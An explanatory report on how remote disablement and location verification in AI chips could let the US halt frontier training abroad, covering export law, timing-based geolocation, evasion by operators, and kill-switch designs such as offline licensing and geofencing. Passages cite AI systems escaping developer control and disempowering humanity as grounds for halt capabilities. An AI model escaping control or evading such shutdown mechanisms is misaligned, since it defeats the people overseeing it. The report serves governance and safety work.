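# Remote disablement and location verification in AI chips as a means of halting AI training abroad

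## What would halting AI training abroad involve?

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing an AI chip without physical access to it, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission. Location verification means confirming from outside that a chip is where it is supposed to be. Researchers and lawmakers in the United States have taken up both ideas because American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that train the most advanced AI models, and a growing number of those chips are in other countries. These features might help the US government enforce a halt, meaning a demand it makes that a particular AI training run, or all frontier training at a site, stop.

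### What a training run needs

An AI company trains a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model as it goes. Running the finished model for users is called inference. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that both need chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, but at very different scales. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). A cluster of only a few GPUs can then run the finished model. The training chips must also exchange data at very high speed throughout the run, so developers gather them in large, purpose-built sites.

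Frontier training runs are long. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models and data centres, finds that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, perhaps in 2027, because beyond that point a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. Smaller runs leave much less time to react. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could already do 23 runs of that size each month, so each would take little more than a day of the whole site's computing.

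Stopping a training run does not erase its progress, either. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and Barnett notes that the leading openly available models take up only about one terabyte. A company that lost its chips halfway through could move the latest checkpoint to other chips and resume, if it could find enough of them.

### The parties to a run abroad

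The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has acknowledged in its guidance that one data centre can involve several companies, with different ones owning the building, owning the chips, guarding the premises and using the computing power. For a halt, five parties matter:

- The chip designer, usually Nvidia, which also writes the firmware, the low-level software that controls how a chip starts and runs.
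- The owner of the chips.
- The operator, which runs the data centre and controls access to the chips day to day. It may also be the owner.
- The AI company that is training the model, often as a tenant.
- The host state, on whose territory the data centre stands.

Most of them are present at Stargate UAE, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi. Gulf Today (2025) reported that G42, a company backed by the Emirati state, would build it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It projects that in early 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison.

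Because OpenAI is an American company, the US government could order it to stop training abroad without interfering with any chips. Halting training is harder when the AI company, the owner and the operator are all foreign and the host state is unwilling to step in. A data centre's location does not settle which case applies, because many systems are available remotely, for instance through cloud services (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

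### How US law follows a chip

BIS controls three kinds of movement: export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. A licence approves a particular destination and user. The controls still apply after a chip is sold, so a foreign company that resells it without the required licence is liable under US law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes this principle as "the law follows the goods". Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are responsible for a reseller's conduct only if they had "knowledge" of its plans, though BIS forbids them to deliberately avoid finding out.

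*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets data centres approved in advance receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also covered renting chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS uses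 to add up the power of different chips. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips are installed, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must obtain a licence, even if they had no role in the original purchase. Sites that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

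None of this gives American officials physical access to the building. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but to arrest anyone the Justice Department has to bring an indictment and secure an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can practically trace chips in foreign hands without a cooperation agreement between governments, since the work requires company records and possibly inspections. The Commerce Department says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for host states that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Most of those penalties affect future trade, so the operator keeps the chips it already has and could finish a three-month run before the penalties did it much harm.

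The US government's legal authority to order a halt is also uncertain. The new rule's conditions cover where the chips go and who receives their computing power, so an approved operator that trains a model for an approved customer complies, however dangerous the model may be. The government would probably have to include a power to stop training runs in the licence, or issue another rule.

Congress has considered using ownership to narrow the gap between authority over chips and possession of them. Khawam describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill would exempt trusted American cloud companies from some licence requirements abroad, provided the chips stay under their ownership and control. The US government could order an American owner to halt training, although the host state would still control the site.

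### Showing where, showing what, and stopping

A mechanism in or around a chip might show where the chip is, show what its users are doing with it, or stop the chip from running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate engineering tasks.

Location checks can time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted computer at a known place. Usage reports might cover how much computing a training run has used, or how many chips its developer has linked together, ideally without exposing the model or the data. The main design for stopping a chip is offline licensing, in which the chip works only while it holds an unexpired, signed permission.

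The measures for halting AI training abroad are not equally close to use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology for several dozen measures. It gives a "low", the grade for ideas that lack even a working prototype, to location tracking through chip hardware and to hardware that monitors or restricts a chip's use. It gives a "high" to data-centre controls, including remote disablement (commonly called kill switches). But someone has to install those controls on site, which in a foreign country requires the consent of the operator or the host state.

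Location verification is now closer to deployment than remote disablement. Avellar and Grunewald count timing-based checks among the methods that regulators and companies could put in place in about a year, because existing chips can prove their identity with a secret key. They note that the methods on their list detect violations but do not by themselves enforce the rules, and none of them switches a chip off.

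### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

The US is interested in chip location largely because of smuggling, or diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. Smugglers can easily fool checks that rely on paper records and site visits. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly filled the approved site with dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already on their way to China. One of them is also alleged to have posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A location check would have been much harder to fake, because a dummy server cannot return a timed reply signed with a real chip's key.

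Congress has been working on the Chip Security Act, a bill about verifying where exported chips are. Location checks alone would not halt training at a licensed site, because they flag only chips that are somewhere they should not be. Even a lock that shut down misplaced chips would not stop the training, because the chips would be where the licence allows them to be.

Barnett recommends that new chips have to prove their location in order to function, with no way for the owner to turn the check off. This would combine location verification with a means of disabling the chip, and whoever judged the chip's replies could in principle stop it by rejecting a truthful one. However, the designers would have to decide to allow that, and they would not need to do so to catch smugglers.

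### The case for a power to halt

The most developed arguments for being able to halt AI training come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that developers are not on course to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. Barnett and colleagues name four dangers that might lead governments to want a halt: AI systems that pursue their own goals and disempower humanity, malicious use of AI for bioweapons or large cyberattacks, wars set off by an AI arms race, and an extreme concentration of power. They want governments to build the ability to halt training before they need it, partly because they suspect that leaders may act only after serious harm. They also list emergency measures for that situation, such as shutting down a data centre where an AI system has escaped its developer's control.

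*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs above 10^22 would require approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

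They argue for including every country because developers outside a pause would eventually catch up. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but other countries did not, the next developer would probably get there in a couple of years. On this reasoning, a large enough data centre in a third country matters as much as one in Texas.

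Barnett's more recent paper argues more modestly that governments should keep the option of a halt open, even if they see no need for one today. He thinks training is the stage to control because it still needs large, visible sites, whereas a finished model can spread to small clusters that nobody is watching. He warns that a halt is becoming harder to achieve as chips reach more countries through smuggling and ordinary sales.

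Better training methods weaken any limit based on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run one-tenth the size would match today's result in about seven months to two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that, for this reason, a cap on training compute would not pause progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which makes their scheme far more intrusive. They concede that it would also give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

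Most of this work assumes an agreement led by the United States and China, in which other states would join and each side would check the other. Much less attention goes to a halt that Washington imposed on its own, at a site in a country that had not agreed to one. O'Gara and colleagues come closer to this case when they suggest that governments might one day license chips for use by "less trusted actors". In the November rule, the US government states a narrower aim than any of these, which is to keep companies based in China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, for fear that the models would serve weapons programmes, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

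## How can a chip's location be checked remotely?

The leading method for checking an AI chip's location is to time its answers to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby. The timing shows roughly where the chip is without giving the server access to the customer's data.

### Timing a signed reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, made an early case for using this method to enforce export controls. An implementation plan of the same name, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on it with interviews with seven professors. In outline, a check has four steps:

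1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. This proof of identity is called attestation.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to the chip it meant to reach.
4. The server takes the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, known as the round-trip time, and works out how far away the chip could be.

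Recent chips already have the parts for this. According to Nvidia, the H100 generation introduced an on-chip "root of trust", a protected component that the chip's other security features rely on. But a GPU cannot run the whole exchange alone, so an ordinary processor beside it handles the network traffic. Under the implementation plan, that processor could pass on signed replies but not copy the key.

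The calculation in the fourth step is short:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula halves the round-trip time because the signal travels there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows for up to 100 km of distance. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so a stricter version uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. This allows for up to 150 km per millisecond of round trip, a limit no equipment can exceed.

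Suppose a company says that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the server if the signal travels at the speed of light in optical fibre, or within 750 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. The reply does not prove that the chip is in Johor, because Singapore itself, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km of the server.

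Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. When the chip is near a restricted country, the landmarks must be near the chip. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a server in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the chip answers in less than 6 milliseconds, or less than 4 by the stricter bound. The implementation plan therefore calls for more landmarks around Taiwan and South Korea than elsewhere.

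### Why a delay cannot bring a chip closer

An operator could delay a chip's replies to hide its location, but this would only make the chip look farther away. The chip cannot prepare its answer early, because it has to sign a number it has not yet received, and the answer cannot travel faster than light. A round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore, about 2,600 km apart, takes at least 17 milliseconds over the best connection physically possible, so delaying replies could not make a chip in Shenzhen match the 5 milliseconds expected of one in Johor.

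A slow reply, however, proves very little, because the chip may be in a forbidden country or may just have a poor connection. Internet traffic often takes roundabout routes. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, though the direct distance is about 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul.

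IAPS proposes setting a time limit and treating any chip that misses it as unverified. The owner then needs a good enough connection to prove where the chip is. When IAPS applied a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum to real connection times, it concluded that chips might miss it in more than half of cases even when they were in the right place. The implementation plan reduces such errors by taking around 20 measurements in a row, keeping the fastest, and flagging a chip only if the results still look suspicious over hours or days.

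Engineers can get finer estimates by first having the landmarks time one another, which shows how long messages usually take over known distances in that region. But estimates based on usual traffic are easier to distort. A private line faster than the ordinary internet could make a chip look closer than it is, and delays added for only some landmarks could shift its apparent position. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays shifted an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A regulator could sensibly use the finer estimates to decide what to investigate and rely on the physical limit for anything it has to prove.

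### Tests, accuracy and cost

The best-known demonstration is a prototype that ran on an Nvidia H100 chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act* (2025), reports that a small team of general software engineers built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. Its landmark servers ran on Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a full system might not need new machines either.

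The foundation, which supports the bill, puts the median accuracy of timing methods at about 60 miles (97 km) and says they can identify a chip's country almost perfectly. That is too generous, because half of all errors are larger than the median and Johor in Malaysia is much less than 60 miles from Singapore. The claim is fair for the question that matters most to export officers, which is whether a chip in Malaysia has gone to China.

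Academic experiments in locating ordinary computers have produced similar figures. The implementation plan cites a European experiment that was accurate to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and an American one with similar precision using 450. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses whether such methods are practical and worth their cost. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that CSET puts the methods' accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and even perfect accuracy would not show who is using a rented chip.

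A test in June 2026 shows how much accuracy depends on having a landmark nearby. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented chips from cloud providers and timed signals between them and public measuring devices around the world. For a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, measurements from 168 devices placed it within 44 km of the site the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The closest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by the fibre formula means a distance of at most 79 km. An older V100 chip had no landmark that close, and the measurements placed it only to within 270 km of its stated site.

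In another trial, with 30 public servers, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The provider had said the machine was in Sofia, but the timing was also consistent with Reykjavik. As far as these tests could show, the providers were truthful about their locations, so the results show how accurate timing can be when nobody is trying to defeat it.

Trade associations for the chip and technology industries have objected that nobody has validated the method at global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, since the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the evidence. Nvidia has begun to deploy a version through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company plans to require neoclouds (newer companies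 whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network figure is based on an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. No one has yet tested that estimate by running a network on that scale, but even the upper figure is about what 400 H100s cost in 2025.

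IAPS also suggested a use more directly related to halting training: looking for large groups of chips responding from one place, since these might be training a model. This would require locating chips to within a few kilometres, which is more precise than any of the figures above. Location checks can help an official confirm that a known site still has its chips, but they are poorly suited to finding a secret site.

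### Why GPS is a poor fit

GPS can be accurate to about three metres in good conditions, but its signals are weak and often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. A chip would also need an antenna, and there is little spare room for one.

The larger problem with GPS is that its location reports can be faked. A receiver works out its own position from the signals it picks up, then reports the result. Ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone near the receiver can broadcast false ones, and IAPS notes that researchers have done so with equipment costing around $200. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments showing anything wrong. AI companies cannot use the encrypted signals available to military receivers.

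Timing avoids this weakness because the landmark measures the delay itself instead of relying on what the chip reports. Nvidia's own location software does not use GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. But according to the implementation plan, authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites could supplement timing at data centres close to a border, if the owners agree to install antennas.

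### Inspections, video checks and return requests

Officials can also inspect chips in person. Avellar and Grunewald compare timing-based checks with five other ways of checking on a chip after export. They rated effectiveness and access using their own judgement, since no trial has compared the methods directly.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
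| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, obscure company structures |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Dummy equipment, impostors |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Faked video |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Faked video |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers, replicas |
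| Timing | High | Not invasive | False delays, copied keys, chips that are offline |

An on-site inspector compares the serial numbers on the machines with a list of what should be there. This takes a lot of staff, and BIS has few. A single export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that in-person inspections "don't really happen". Nvidia will also send its own inspectors to customers, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

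The Super Micro case, whose defendants include an executive and another senior employee, suggests that an inspection can fail even when it takes place. If the allegations are true, inspectors could not rely on the labels and serial numbers on the dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs, look for signs of tampering on the stickers, and check the people they meet against a list of names supplied in advance. The strongest test they mention is to have a powered-on chip produce a signed reply, which combines the visit with the attestation that timing checks use.

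Video is cheaper. BIS or an approved auditor could monitor the chips through fixed cameras, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material, or direct an employee to walk through the building with a camera. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor should make requests that staff could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can have their own identity keys and be placed within view of one another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another.

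Under the random return scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, a request for 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. The disruption would be modest, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff already replaced about 0.45% of them each year.

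Return requests need a register of who owns each chip, and BIS does not have one. They also need trained staff and secure storage at the receiving offices, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

One proposal would use timing as the constant first check, video to follow up on anything odd, and site visits for the most serious cases. It cites Iraq as a warning that inspectors who visit only listed sites will miss the others, because routine inspections of nuclear facilities there missed a secret weapons programme in the 1980s.

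All of these methods except document checks need some cooperation from the site. Even timing does, because data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the operator must let the landmark's messages through. An operator who intends to defy a halt could refuse, and a host state could bar inspectors.

### Compromised landmarks, copied keys and silent chips

Someone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify its timing measurements and make the location check less reliable. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. The risk is greatest for landmarks inside the country that officials want to monitor, although these landmarks also give the most precise results.

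Honest mistakes can also affect a location check. In Alpay and Alpay's test, one device reported an impossibly fast reply, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers had to discard it.

A location check can tolerate some false landmarks by combining measurements from many. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) does this with signed messages and statistics that still give a sound result when a large fraction of the participants cheat. If the chip does the timing itself, as it might in a design that locks a chip outside an approved area, a data centre could set up imitation landmarks on its own network, Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, told Semiconductor Engineering. He proposes that the landmarks prove their identity to the chip as well.

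Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could move the chip and use the key on another machine at the original site to answer location checks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, which a government might have. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.

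Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by the slight physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to add to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so forms a fingerprint. A number sent with each request changes the race, so an old answer won't work. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many such numbers before selling the chip.

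Tee and Happel tested chip fingerprinting on 24 rented H200 chips, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tested the other two against it. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100%. The test was demanding for its size because all the chips were the same model. But 24 chips are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands in a large fleet, and Tee and Happel do not yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, heat or years of use.

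The program can help to identify a chip, but it is also far too slow to serve as the timed reply. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would correspond to 2,900 km at the speed of light in fibre. Alpay and Alpay identify chips from tiny differences in the time each part takes to reach memory. Their fingerprint stayed stable through six hours of heavy use, but they showed only that it could tell two different Nvidia products apart, not two chips of the same model.

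The simplest way to avoid a timing check is to keep the chip from responding. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond, so a smuggler who diverts it before installation produces no suspicious timing data. The owner of an installed chip could switch it off or disconnect the whole site from the network, but a smuggler who wants to use the chip must eventually turn it on again.

Most of the proposed remedies treat a chip's failure to respond as a warning sign. IAPS recommends a central register of chips and their expected locations, so that officials would notice missing chips, and the implementation plan would require owners to report when they sell or retire a chip. IAPS thinks that with a register in place, faking locations on a large scale would be impractical for most companies. It expects the system only to slow down and occasionally expose governments that do not care whether anyone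 finds out.

Officials would still have to investigate each chip that did not respond, and its owner could keep using it until they acted. The implementation plan suggests that chips might eventually slow down or stop automatically after repeated failed checks. It advises against this until the checks have proved accurate and secure, because a network fault could otherwise disable an innocent owner's chips.

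## How could a chip be switched off remotely?

A failed location check does not by itself stop a chip. To stop one remotely, somebody must first build in a lock, meaning a circuit or a piece of firmware that can prevent the chip from computing. Researchers have proposed four main designs:

- Stop command: the chip runs until it receives an order to stop.
- Offline licensing: the chip runs only while it holds an unexpired, signed permission.
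- Geofencing: the chip runs only while it can show that it is in an approved area.
- Limits on speed or links: the chip keeps running, but too slowly, or connected to too few other chips, for a large training run.

Most versions use digital signatures. The authority in charge of the lock keeps a secret signing key, and each chip holds a matching public key. The chip can use the public key to confirm that a message is genuine, but the key can't be used to forge one.

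| Design | What the chip needs | Who holds the signing key | Connection | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A receiver that checks commands, and a lock | Whoever may order a stop | Needed when the order goes out | The chip keeps running |
| Offline licensing | A usage meter, a record of used licences, and a lock | One or more regulators, or the manufacturer | Not needed, since licences can arrive by hand | The chip runs until its licence expires |
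| Geofencing | An identity key, a lock and, in one design, a radio | Whoever runs the location checks | Needed regularly | The chip stops soon afterwards |
| Speed or link limits | Circuits that restrict memory or networking | Whoever may change the limit | Needed only to change the limit | The existing limit stays in place |

### Stop commands

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a design for a module that disables or slows a GPU on command. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, which the module checks against a stored secret key and a counter. The counter prevents anyone from replaying an old message. The module reads the message from data on its way to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor an AI model running on the chip can see.

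Forzani wrote the design in a hardware description language and tested it on two GPU designs. The module would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and check each command in about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond.

The hard part of switching off a chip remotely is delivering the command, because the operator controls what reaches the chip and can block it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring permission is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. Forzani tried to hide the command in ordinary-looking sentences for the AI model to process, but statistical analysis could pick out the sentences, and the program that decoded them was also recognisable. Stop commands make more sense where the operator wants them to work, for instance as protection against an AI system that its developer can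 no longer control.

### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, a chip stops when its licence runs out, so an authority can stop it by declining to renew the licence, without sending the chip anything.

Two American research organisations set out the idea in 2024. One of them, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that every high-performance data-centre chip carry a security module. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compared this to the product licences that unlock commercial software.

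As O'Gara and colleagues describe, RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* divided the system into three parts. A licence grants a set amount of use, a meter measures that use, and a "throttling action" slows or stops the chip when the amount is used up. The meter could measure running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved between chips. The last of these would affect large training runs most.

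James Petrie then worked out a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence as a small signed file with a licence number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His example allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, would use that up in just under seven days. The lock works as follows:

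1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence.
2. The firmware checks that the licence carries the regulator's signature, names this chip, and has a higher number than any licence the chip has already used.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

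The owner of a site with no internet connection could email its chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also allows for renewal by physical delivery, and for an expired licence to slow the chip instead of stopping it.

An owner who expected a halt might request licences early and save them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. In his simplest design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it is turned off.

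Petrie does not say which body should sign the licences, but he advises against having chipmakers do it, because they have a commercial interest in approving their own customers. Chipmakers would still have power under his scheme, since the lock and the regulator's public key would both be part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. Nvidia would therefore have to cooperate, and it could later remove the lock with another update.

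### How quickly would a licence stop a run?

Suppose a data centre abroad has 100,000 chips with 30-day licences, and the expiry dates are spread evenly across the month. If the US government stops renewing them, about 3,333 chips stop each day. A training run that needs 80,000 chips falls short after six days, when 20,000 have stopped. The last chip stops on day 30. The general rule is:

days until the run falls short = licence length × (1 − chips needed ÷ chips installed)

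With 7-day licences, the same run would fall short after about 1.4 days. With 90-day licences, it would take 18 days.

If all the chips have the same expiry date, they all keep running until that date and then stop together. The wait could be one day or 30, depending on when the government decides to act.

The operator could also reload the latest checkpoint and continue more slowly on fewer chips. In the staggered example, the chips could still do 1.5 million chip-days of work after the order, as much as the full site does in 15 days. A run with less work than that left could in principle finish, though the operator would lose some time rearranging the work as chips shut off. At a site as large as Fairwater Atlanta, a run the size of the original GPT-4's would probably finish before a 30-day licence could stop it.

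Shorter licences would speed up a halt but cause more accidental outages, because a chip would stop whether its renewal was deliberately refused or the licence server had failed. If the chips in the example renewed only on the day their licences expired, a five-day server failure would accidentally stop about 16,700 of them.

The usual protection is to renew early. If each chip renewed when it had 10 days left, no failure shorter than 10 days would do any harm. But an order to halt would also have no effect for the first 10 days. After that, 5,000 chips would stop each day, and the run would fall short on day 14 instead of day 6.

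Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore contact by satellite or carry the licences in on storage devices. Petrie and Aarne's group gives the example of chips that must install an update every three months to keep working, and would let the authority shorten this interval in an emergency. However, the shorter interval would itself arrive in an update, and an operator who saw it coming could delay installing it until the current period ran out.

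### Locks built into the hardware

Firmware locks depend on a few components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. Petrie's embedded design would instead spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an essential function such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers on, each block would generate a random number and enable its function only after receiving a licence signed for that number.

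To run the chip without permission, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. Each licence request would also send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their sites offline to protect secrets.

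The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three papers on it in 2025. In the design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a smaller chip that can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processors could work together to add up the computation used to train a model and block any step that would take the total over a limit.

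FlexHEG could also require a licence only for very large training runs. The authority could then halt one run without stopping other work at the site, which an on-off licence could not do. If a licence expired, the chip could fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters or running approved models. Petrie and colleagues compare this fallback to a bill of rights, because it limits the power of whoever issues the licences.

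The guarantee processor could be part of a new chip or an addition to an existing one. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour adapting the network card, because data already passes through it between servers. An existing prototype measures a chip's power use, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but blocking that work would require control over the chip or its data. Putting the processor inside new chips would be more secure, but those chips would take years to replace the ones already in use.

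### Geofencing

Geofencing makes a chip's permission to run depend on where it is. It could use the same timing checks that verify location, and lock the chip if it fails them.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detailed design that puts a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock in the same package as the GPU. At each approved site, a licensed phone company or another independent network operator would run a small private 5G cell. A regulator, or someone acting for it, would challenge the chip through that cell at random times. If the chip sent a fast, authentic reply from an approved cell, it would receive a short "lease", signed by the regulator, to continue computing. If the leases stopped, even because someone had cut the radio link, the chip would stop computing until it passed another check.

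Temporary leases reduce the harm from false alarms. If a check fails, PowerCATS, an earlier design that sends its timing signals through power lines, erases a key that the chip needs to start up. Rajaraman and colleagues tested a similar permanent lock on simulated data from 20 chips in the right place, with 1,000 checks each. They set the time limit so that one in 1,000 replies from such chips would be too slow, and the lock disabled 11 of the 20. With leases, no chip in the right place stopped for more than one round.

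To catch cheats who pass only some checks, the regulator would flag any chip that failed nine or more of its last 1,000. In simulations where an operator moved a chip to a forbidden place and sent its replies through a cable to the approved cell, this rule caught all 20 chips with a 100 km cable and 14 of 20 with a 50 km cable. The simulations tested one chip at a time on an otherwise empty network, and nobody has yet built the hardware.

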